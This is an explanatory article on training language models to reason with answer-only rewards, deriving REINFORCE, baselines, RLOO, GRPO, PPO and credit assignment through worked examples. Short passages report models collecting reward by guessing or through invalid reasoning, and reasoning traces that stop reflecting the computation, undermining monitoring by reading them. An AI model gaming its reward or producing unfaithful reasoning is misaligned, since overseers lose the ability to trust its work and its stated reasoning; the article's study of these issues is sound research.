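# Training language models to reason by policy gradient with reward only for correct final answers

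## What does it mean to train reasoning by rewarding only the answer?

Large language models solve many problems better when they write out their reasoning before answering. Since late 2024, a common way to improve this reasoning has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question with a known answer, and a program checks only the final answer. If it is right, the training procedure makes the whole attempt, including the reasoning, more probable. It is not obvious why rewarding only the answer should improve the hundreds or thousands of words that come before it.

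A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The vocabulary often exceeds 50,000 tokens (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). To produce text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the output ends. Because the draw is random, two attempts at the same question usually differ. Training by trial depends on these differences, because it works by favoring some attempts over others. The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, so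 a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens.

A rollout is one complete sampled output, consisting of a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and a final answer. The model produces both as ordinary tokens, so a formatting convention is needed to tell them apart. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a pair of tags encloses the trace, and the model puts its answer in a marked box. A program called the verifier extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

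### One question, one update

In an invented example, the model is asked how many rolls remain after a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 59. The reference answer is 25. Suppose the training software samples four rollouts from the current model, and they share the same opening words and differ only in their arithmetic.

| Rollout | Multiplication | Subtraction | Final answer | Reward |
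|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 12 = 84 | 84 − 59 = 25 | 25 | 1 |
| B | 7 × 12 = 74 | 74 − 59 = 15 | 15 | 0 |
| C | 7 × 12 = 84 | 84 − 59 = 35 | 35 | 0 |
| D | 7 × 12 = 74 | 74 − 59 = 25 | 25 | 1 |

The verifier uses only the final answers. The procedure subtracts the average reward, here one half, from each rollout's reward. This average is called the baseline, and the difference is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected. A and D have an advantage of plus one half, and B and C have an advantage of minus one half. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in A and D slightly more probable at its position, and each token in B and C slightly less probable. It then samples new rollouts from the updated model, on this question or another, and repeats the process.

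In this one update, the correct product, 84, occurs once in a rewarded rollout and once in an unrewarded one, so the two adjustments cancel. The same is true of the wrong product, 74, so the model has learned nothing about the multiplication. It has learned something true about the subtraction (after 84, prefer 25 to 35) and something false (after 74, prefer 25 to 15). Repetition can correct this, because double slips that cancel should be rare. Over many samples, traces containing 84 will end in the right answer more often than those containing 74, so the net adjustment will favour 84, although D will still get full reward every time it appears.

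Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would instead train the model on a worked solution to the baker problem, raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The model makes no attempt of its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two weaknesses in this kind of training. The model only practises continuing correct text, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included, so errors accumulate. Training also scores the text word by word, while users care about the whole output. Reinforcement learning deals with both weaknesses, because the model practises on its own output and the reward applies to all of it. But the model gets less information from each rollout than from a worked solution, because it receives a single yes or no instead of being shown what to write at every token.

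### Marking the answer or marking the steps

A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. The alternative, a process reward, scores individual steps of the trace, so it would give C credit for its multiplication and penalize D for its first line.

The obvious objection to process rewards is that they take human labour to produce. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome rewards at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of nearly 8,800 grade-school word problems. Annotators read each problem, its reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because the annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 labelled steps. Outcome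 labels don't need annotators, because every answer in GSM8K is a whole number that a program can compare with the reference answer.

Uesato and colleagues found that training with easy-to-collect labels for final answers produced almost as many correct answers as a process-based method. A model trained on its own correct-answer solutions got 23.5% of the test problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model that imitated human-written solutions, which the team counted as process-based. Both figures use the most common answer among 96 samples. This is a strong practical argument for outcome rewards if only the final answer matters. The team also measured how often a right answer rested on a wrong step, and found that keeping this error low required feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it.

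Another advantage of outcome rewards is that a policy cannot earn them by writing persuasively. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, a second model learns to predict which texts people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. A policy can then raise its score with text that merely looks convincing. Outcome rewards come from a string comparison that ignores how a solution reads, so a fluent, confident and wrong one gets 0. A policy can still earn reward by guessing, however. With five options to choose from, a blind guess collects the full reward one time in five. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) therefore seems to put it too strongly when it describes RLVR as effective at preventing reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the intended task. Srivastava and Aggarwal still count reward hacking among the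 persistent problems of reinforcement learning for language models.

The method also requires a way to check whether the final answer is correct. Mathematics and programming suit it because outputs can be checked against a reference answer or a set of tests. No such verifier exists where the right answer is ambiguous, a limitation that *SARL* (2026) calls a bottleneck.

### From REINFORCE to R1-Zero

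The algorithm is much older than the models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of learning rules for small neural networks with random outputs and named it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The rule changes each parameter by the product of a step size, the reward minus a baseline, and a measure of how the parameter affected the probability of the network's output. Williams proved that the average change is in a direction that increases expected reward. He also gave an "episodic" version, in which the network acts over several time steps and receives one reward at the end. When each time step is a token, this version is the same as the baker's update.

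Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook applied REINFORCE to text generation. Each action was the choice of the next word, and the reward came at the end of the sequence, as a score for overlap with a human-written translation, summary or caption. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words there are 10^40 possible ten-word sequences, so a model that starts by choosing at random will almost never produce a good one to reward. They therefore started from a model that had already learned by imitation, and gradually shifted it to its own predictions. Answer-only training of reasoning also depends on a good starting model.

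*STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), moved from rewarding text to rewarding reasoning. They prompted the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with a few worked examples and had it write a trace and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on those, and used the improved model to write the traces for the next round. The last part of each round looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model wrote the texts, which were selected by checking the answers against the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0, because discarding a wrong rollout has the same effect as multiplying its contribution by zero. It is only an approximation because STaR used the model's most probable output instead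 of sampling as REINFORCE does, and made several updates on the same batch.

Questions that the model always failed contributed nothing to training, so the loop eventually stalled. The fix was to show the model the correct answer, have it write a trace leading to that answer, and then train on the trace as though there had been no hint. On CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, 68.8% with the basic loop and 72.5% with hints added. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% with direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the full method raised accuracy from 5.8% with direct answers to 10.7%, which was still low.

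*STaR* also reports where the loop breaks down. GPT-2, a weaker model, could not get started even on arithmetic. Sampling more randomly to find more correct answers made things worse, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning behind them, like the baker's rollout D. In the arithmetic task, the model's traces became meaningless once it trained on such answers.

Training language models to reason gained public attention when OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It reports that, with one attempt per problem, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. It is uncertain how far this counts as evidence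 for answer-only training, because OpenAI did not publish the reward, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers believed human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning were also used in training.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was far more open about its models R1-Zero and R1, and published its account in *Nature* in September 2025. According to the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, the models tried various approaches to mathematics and coding problems and received 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The reward depended on reaching correct answers, not on following reasoning examples that people had selected. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) treats this difference as the main innovation. R1's training also included a second yes-or-no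 reward, for keeping to the required format. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. R1, whose training added a stage under human supervision, scored 79.8% on the same benchmark, less than two points higher.

By 2026 the method was routine. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant paradigm for the later training of reasoning models and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the de facto algorithm. GRPO computes its baseline from several rollouts of the same question, as in the baker example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account from October, says more cautiously that developers often use RLVR in fine-tuning. Neither source measures how many companies use it, and companies have published little about how they train the leading commercial models, but these descriptions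 seem fair for published research.

Although this method is widely used, it is still unclear what the reward shapes. The verifier checks only the few tokens of the final answer, but the update changes the probability of every token in the trace, so training may well strengthen writing habits that nobody intended to reward. It is also unclear which steps deserve credit. In the baker example, the update reinforced a false subtraction in a trace with only two lines of arithmetic, and a trace thousands of tokens long offers many more chances for this to happen.

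A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI hoped to monitor each model by reading its hidden trace, "assuming it is faithful and legible", but an outcome reward does not directly encourage either property. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports tasks on which the trace had little influence on the answer by the end of training. On those tasks, training the model to answer without a trace improved accuracy by about as much as training with one.

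## How does one reward for the answer become an update to every token?

The update in the baker example follows from REINFORCE, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning trace, y for the final answer, π(z, y | x) for the probability that the policy gives a rollout, and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is the average over everything the model might write:

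J = Σ π(z, y | x) r(y)

The sum runs over all traces and answers. Since r is 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for the rest, J is the probability that the model answers x correctly. Training moves the parameters along the gradient, ∇J, which is the direction that raises J fastest. The gradient has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which J changes with that parameter.

### From one reward to a sum over tokens

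The verifier is a string comparison, so it has no slope to follow. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, a step-by-step blog post, points out that the parameters matter only through the probabilities of the different rollouts. The gradient is therefore

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(z, y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible texts. REINFORCE gets round the problem with a rule from calculus, the log-derivative identity: the derivative of log f is the derivative of f divided by f. It follows that ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting this gives

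∇J = Σ π(z, y | x) r(y) ∇log π(z, y | x) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(z, y | x) ]

Here E means the average over rollouts sampled from the model, which can be estimated from a few samples. The training software draws some rollouts, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability, multiplies it by that rollout's reward and takes the mean. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

The tokens come in at the next step. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

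log π(z, y | x) = Σ log π(token t | x, all tokens before t)

A rollout of 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 gradients, each multiplied by the same reward. The resulting update is correct on average, but it gets noisier as the rollout gets longer.

Every token in a rollout gets the same multiplier, but the direct effect is largest where the model was unsure what to write and small on tokens it would have written anyway. Before each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other token's logit, the gradient is the negative of that token's probability. Suppose that after "7 × 12 =" the model gives 84 a probability of 0.6 and 74 a probability of 0.3, treating each number as one token.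 A rewarded rollout containing 84 pushes the logit of 84 up by 0.4 units and that of 74 down by 0.3. A rewarded rollout containing 74 pushes the logit of 74 up by 0.7 and that of 84 down by 0.6. A sampled token that already had a probability of 0.999 pushes its own logit up by only 0.001.

Supervised fine-tuning also follows the gradient of the log-probability of a text, with a weight of 1 on every example. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes most reinforcement learning on language models as supervised learning on outputs the model generated itself. If the algorithm subtracts nothing from the reward, the model imitates only its correct rollouts, much as in *STaR*. The algorithms that follow differ mainly in how they weight each rollout.

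### Why a baseline does no harm

Subtracting a baseline b replaces r with r − b. This adds a term to the gradient, and the average of that term is zero:

E[ b ∇log π ] = b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof holds only if the baseline b is the same whichever rollout the model produces. It can depend on the question or on other rollouts, but not on the rollout whose log-probability gradient it multiplies.

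Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average. Suppose a model makes a single yes-or-no choice, gets it right a quarter of the time, and has one parameter, the logit of the right option. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.75 for a right choice and −0.25 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, a right choice contributes 0.75 and a wrong one contributes 0, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a right choice contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047.

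Subtracting the average reward often reduces the variance, but not always. If the same model were right nine times in ten, subtracting the average would increase it. For long texts the average is usually a sensible choice, because it is close to the best constant baseline whenever right and wrong rollouts have gradients of similar size.

### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Suppose the software samples eight rollouts for one question and the verifier accepts two, so the average reward is 0.25. The table shows the number that multiplies each token's term in the update under each of four rules.

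| Rule | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | +1 | 0 |
| Reward minus the group's mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward minus the mean of the other seven (RLOO) | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With the group's mean reward as the baseline, the two correct rollouts have a total weight of +1.5 and the six wrong ones have a total weight of −1.5. The mean includes each rollout's own reward, which breaks the condition in the proof above, but the effect is small. The expected update still has the right direction and is seven eighths of its proper size.

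RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) fixes this by comparing each rollout only with the others. For a correct rollout, one of the other seven is correct, so its advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. For a wrong one, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is 0 − 2/7 = −0.286. Both are exactly 8/7 of the figures in the row above. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO to the training of language models on human preferences. In its comparison, RLOO made better use of its samples than a method that trained only on the best rollout of each group, because the rollouts that method discarded still helped to set RLOO's baseline and received their own weights.

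GRPO divides the deviations from the mean by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, which is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Some software uses seven instead of eight in the denominator of the standard deviation, which gives weights of +1.62 for correct rollouts and −0.54 for incorrect ones. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the factors that affect the estimate. The division only makes the step larger within one question, but it matters more across questions because the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all the rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. If seven of the eight had been correct, the single failure would have had a weight of −2.65.

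If all eight rollouts are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In GRPO the standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, and the computing time spent on the group is wasted. This happens often with hard questions. At a success rate of 5%, eight rollouts all fail about 66% of the time, and sixteen all fail about 44% of the time.

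### What PPO and GRPO add

The derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. In practice, generating long texts takes a lot of compute, so developers often generate a large batch and take several update steps on it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, to train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question and generated 8,192 rollouts at a time. It split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one pass through them. By the last batch, the model had been updated fifteen times since it generated the rollouts.

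PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm from 2017, handles this with a probability ratio: the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio makes the update approximate what fresh rollouts would have given, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. When the policy has not yet moved, the ratio is 1 and its gradient equals ∇log π, so the formula reduces to REINFORCE with a baseline. PPO then limits the ratio by clipping. With A for the advantage and ε for a small number such as 0.2, each token's objective is

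min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

For a positive advantage, the clipped objective stops rising once the probability ratio passes 1.2, so a token that started with a probability of 0.30 gets no further push once it reaches 0.36. For a negative advantage, the push stops below a ratio of 0.8, or a probability of 0.24 for this token. Clipping thus limits how far one batch of old rollouts can move the model from the policy that produced them.

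How much clipping matters depends on how far the policy moves between batches. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their experiments, and that removing it did not noticeably hurt learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, made only one update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10. Read literally, the formula then limits the update only when the ratio exceeds 11, and never when the advantage is negative. DeepSeek still calls the setting crucial, because lower values cut off the gradients of many tokens and higher ones risked instability.

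For language models, PPO and GRPO usually also include a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally an earlier version of the same model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference probability divided by the current one. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the reference gives a token 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.4, the penalty is 0.19 before scaling. The scaling factor was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model was fairly free to move away from its starting point. Because the penalty does not depend on the reward, a group with identical rewards can still cause a small update.

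### Why many laboratories dropped the critic

PPO and GRPO differ most in where the baseline comes from. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each partial text. In the baker example, a good critic might estimate the chance of success at 0.5 before the multiplication and 0.9 after the model has written 84. Writing 84 would then earn its own credit, whatever happened later in the trace. GRPO has no such estimates and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

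*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for accepting this loss. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token but the reward arrives only at the last one. Dropping the critic reduces the models in memory from three to two, the current policy and the reference, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). However, sampling takes more computation, because a group baseline needs several rollouts of each question.

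Experiments also suggest that the critic's intermediate estimates helped little. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much the advantages rely on these estimates rather than on the reward the rollout received. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ while training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on human preferences, reward fell steadily as reliance on the estimates increased. They argue that the usual concern about noisy gradients comes from policies that start at random, whereas a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Across their datasets and models, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its output. But the reward in those experiments came from a learned model of human preferences, and the work predates the long traces of R1 and its successors.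 The critic was dispensable in these experiments, but it may still be useful for a trace of 30,000 tokens.

Most published work since then has also dropped the critic. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists GRPO for Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, DeepScaleR and Mini-R1, which all followed R1. It also lists two exceptions that keep a critic: TinyZero, which uses PPO, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained with VC-PPO, a PPO variant with a modified critic. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026) still gives lower memory use as the advantage of REINFORCE and RLOO over PPO. *OR Else* points out that GRPO's way of computing advantages and its clipped objective are separate choices, and it replaces the clipping while keeping the group baseline.

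### The trace term and the answer term

The log-probability of a rollout also splits at the point where the trace ends and the answer begins:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

The update therefore has two terms, which *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes out separately. The trace term, A ∇log π(z | x), changes which reasoning z the model tends to write. The answer term, A ∇log π(y | x, z), changes which answer y it gives after that reasoning. Both terms use the same advantage A because there is only one reward.

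When a trace ends with "84 − 59 = 25", the model is almost certain to put 25 in the box. The answer term is then close to zero, just as the update is small for any token with a probability of 0.999, so nearly all the learning comes from changes to the trace. The answer term matters more when the trace doesn't settle the answer, and the model can then improve by guessing better from the same reasoning.

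It helps to regard the trace as a latent variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but that nobody observes or grades directly. Let q(z) be the probability that the model answers correctly after trace z. The overall probability of a correct answer is

p = Σ π(z | x) q(z)

where the sum runs over all traces. Some papers, among them *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), include the answer in z and extract it by a fixed rule, so that their version of q is always 1 or 0, but p is the same. Differentiating the product gives

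∇p = E[ q(z) ∇log π(z | x) ] + E[ ∇q(z) ]

If the model answered many times after the same trace z, the average reward would approach q(z), the probability of a correct answer given that trace. So on average the trace term weights each trace by q(z), even though the verifier never computes it. With a baseline of p, the weight becomes q(z) − p.

Suppose the model writes one of two traces for a question. It writes trace A 20% of the time and then answers correctly 85% of the time. It writes trace B the other 80% of the time and then answers correctly 10% of the time. Its overall success rate p is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.25, the same as in the group of eight. The average weight is 0.85 − 0.25 = +0.60 for A and 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 for B, so training shifts the model towards A. Lucky successes after B average out over many samples, as in the baker example.

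Because q(z) measures only how likely the model is to answer correctly after trace z, an argument with invalid steps that reliably leads to the right answer earns as much reward as a valid one. If every trace leaves the model equally likely to be right, q(z) − p is zero for every trace, so the trace term averages to zero and only the answer term can improve accuracy.

### Maximizing the probability or its logarithm

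REINFORCE maximizes p, the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the questions. Supervised learning normally maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the correct output. For a single question these goals are the same, because log p rises exactly when p does. With many questions they differ, because ∇log p = ∇p / p, which puts much more weight on questions the model rarely gets right. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar side effect. Davis and Recht showed that, with many rollouts, it amounts to maximizing arcsin √p, which multiplies ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

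| Chance of a correct answer | Weight under expected reward | Weight under GRPO | Weight under the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

GRPO is thus a compromise on hard questions, but it also gives extra weight to very easy ones. A step that appears to control noise therefore also changes the training objective.

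Maximizing the logarithm needs little new code. Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by p gives the average of ∇log π over correct rollouts only. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the software sums the gradients of those two and divides by two instead of eight. *RL2ML* (2026) uses the same fact to connect reinforcement learning with maximum likelihood. *ANCORA* (2026) writes it as an advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the mean. In the example, this gives +3 for each correct rollout and −1 for each incorrect one.

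A finite group of rollouts only approximates the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* expands the log of the success rate p as log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 and so on. Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary expected reward corresponds to the first term, and averaging over the correct rollouts among N samples captures the first N terms. At a success rate of 1%, sixteen rollouts give a weight of about 15, while the full logarithm would give 100. More sampling therefore brings the objective closer to the logarithm, whereas for REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

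Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm is the better target. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm or any other rescaling of p over p itself, because a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the optimum, would put all its probability on correct answers under each of them. They compare the choice to one between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is always better. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large differences in practice. With a 3-million-parameter model trained on a million mazes, its method with 4 rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128. On GSM8K, the method improved a 360-million-parameter model more slowly at first than RLOO or GRPO did, but it overtook both after about 30 passes through the data and reached a higher peak. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics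 benchmarks.

These results suggest that the weighting of questions matters for models of these sizes, but they all come from the paper that proposed the method, and the largest model has 4 billion parameters. They don't contradict the argument about the optimum, because real training stops long before reaching it, and Davis and Recht acknowledge that the rescaling may affect how training proceeds.

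The logarithm does not rescue a question on which every sampled rollout fails, since there are no correct rollouts to average. Tang and colleagues avoid this by not sampling the final answer at all. They let the model write a trace, then compute directly the probability that it would give the reference answer next. With q(z) now standing for the probability of that exact answer, they use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

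log p = log E[ q(z) ] ≥ E[ log q(z) ]

Their method, JEPO, maximizes the right-hand side, whose gradient again has a trace term and an answer term:

E[ log q(z) ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log q(z) ]

The trace term is REINFORCE with log q(z) as the reward. The answer term is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, given a trace the model wrote. Every rollout contributes to the answer term, whatever answer the model would have given.

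In the example with traces A and B, log p is −1.39, which corresponds to a success rate of 25%, and the lower bound is −1.87, which corresponds to 15%. The gap closes only when all traces make the answer equally likely. It can become very large, because a trace that makes the answer nearly impossible can greatly lower the bound even if most other traces succeed. To narrow the gap, Tang and colleagues average q over several traces before taking the logarithm. Averaging over two traces raises the bound in the example to −1.72, and with more traces it approaches log p.

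Tang and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, using Llama 3 models and four samples per question. Ordinary training earned the most reward on the training questions because it optimized that reward directly. On held-out questions, the several-trace version did about as well as ordinary training with the 8-billion-parameter model and modestly better with the 70-billion-parameter model, where it reached about 70%. They suspect that ordinary training overfitted the training questions more.

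*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes clear that the logarithm should matter most when q(z) starts near zero. Using q(z) itself as the reward has the same expected effect as a 1-or-0 reward for matching the reference answer, and the model learns nothing from either when q is that small. Suppose one trace raises q from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The change in q is too small to have any effect, but log q rises by 4.6. Where the model already has a reasonable chance of success, the two rewards should largely agree.

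JEPO can also train models on mathematical proofs, for which no simple verifier exists. It outperformed supervised fine-tuning on proofs, but the comparison used the probability that the trained model assigned to the reference text, which is weaker evidence than checking whether the model's own proofs are valid. The method's main limitation is that it credits only the exact reference answer. A verifier can accept both "pi" and "3.1415926". To do the same, JEPO would have to add up the probabilities of every equivalent way of writing the answer, which usually takes too much computation. Tang and colleagues therefore consider ordinary reinforcement learning the better choice when a good verifier is available.

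## Which parts of a long trace earned the reward?

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so they reinforce the mistaken steps and filler in a successful trace and penalize the good steps in a failed one. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which tokens or steps were responsible for the reward.

### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix of the trace is the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there. Before the model writes anything, the value is its overall success rate, p. At the end of the trace it is q(z), and once the model has answered it is 1 or 0. A step's contribution, called its advantage, is the change in value it causes.

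In an invented example, the model has to find x, given that x + y = 10 and 2x − y = 5. The correct answer is 5, and the model gets it right 30% of the time.

| What the model writes | Value before | Value after | Step advantage | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes 10 − x for y | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.70 |
| Slips on a sign and gets x = 15 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.70 |
| Checks x = 15, finds the slip and gets 3x = 15 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.70 |
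| Answers 5 | 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.70 |

The step advantages add up to 0.70, the final reward minus the starting value, because the values in between cancel. Uniform credit assigns the full 0.70 to each of the four steps, so the slip gets the same credit as the substitution. If the model had missed the slip and answered 15, every step would have received −0.30, including the substitution.

This definition of credit is older than reasoning models. RUDDER (2019) predicts the final return from a partial trajectory and credits each step with the change in the prediction, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment. *AutoPSV* (2024) does much the same for written solutions. It trains a model to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and marks a step as wrong if the estimate falls too far. A later section covers such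 methods.

The value of a prefix depends on both its text and the model that continues it. If the model learned to catch every sign error, the value after the slip would rise to nearly 0.80, and the slip's advantage would be close to zero. A step's advantage therefore measures how much the step helped this model reach the answer, so an invalid step can have a positive advantage.

### Why uniform credit is right on average

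Uniform credit gives the slip in this rollout the wrong credit, but averaging over other rollouts corrects the error. Of the rollouts that contain the slip, 40% end correctly and receive +0.70, and 60% end wrongly and receive −0.30. The slip's average credit is therefore +0.10, compared with +0.50 across all continuations from the same point, 80% of which end correctly.

Both averages are positive, but the probabilities of the possible continuations must add up to 1, so a continuation that earns less than the average loses probability to the others. Suppose the model makes the slip 20% of the time at this point. The other continuations then succeed 90% of the time and receive +0.60 on average. Treating the slip as a single token, the rule for logits from the previous section gives its expected push:

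0.2 × 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.60 × 0.2 = −0.08

The first term comes from rollouts with the slip, which raise its logit a little. The second comes from rollouts without it, which lower its logit more. With the true step advantages, the expected push is 0.2 × (−0.40), which is also −0.08, so uniform credit gives the same average update as perfect credit. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased, so the same holds for any question.

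Uniform credit adds noise. In this example the variance of the push on the slip's logit is 0.040 with uniform credit and 0.014 with true step advantages, so uniform credit needs about 2.8 times as many rollouts for the same precision. That figure counts only rollouts that reach this exact point. A long trace hardly ever repeats word for word, so in practice the noise has to average out across different questions and wordings, through the parameters they share. This works only to the extent that the model processes different sign errors similarly.

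### How much a yes or no can tell

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per rollout. This comes to 0.88 bits at the 30% success rate of the example but only about 0.08 bits at 1%. A success at 1% is very informative, worth 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and the 99 failures were nearly certain anyway. It takes about 12 rollouts at a 1% success rate to get as much information as one rollout at 50%.

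Suppose one step in a 1,000-step trace is decisive, and every step is equally likely to be that one. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information. A reward for a correct final answer provides at most 1 bit per rollout at a 50% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%, so identifying the step takes at least 10 rollouts in the first case and more than 120 in the second. Giving every step equal credit is not designed to reach these minimums.

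A worked solution carries far more information than a correct-or-incorrect reward, which provides at most one bit per rollout. If the model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of one half, the solution carries 500 bits, though many of them concern wording rather than reasoning. Updates from the one-bit reward can still be large, because it scales a gradient with billions of entries, both helpful and unhelpful.

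### How noise grows with length

The gradient estimate for a rollout of T tokens is a sum of T terms, one per token. Its variance is the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the sum of their T(T − 1)/2 pairwise covariances. If the covariances are negligible, the variance grows in proportion to T. In the worst case, when the terms tend to rise and fall together, it grows with T². Jang (2026) set this out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct his earlier claim that treating each token as a separate action makes the variance worse. When the only reward comes at the end, treating the rollout as one action or as T actions gives exactly the same estimate.

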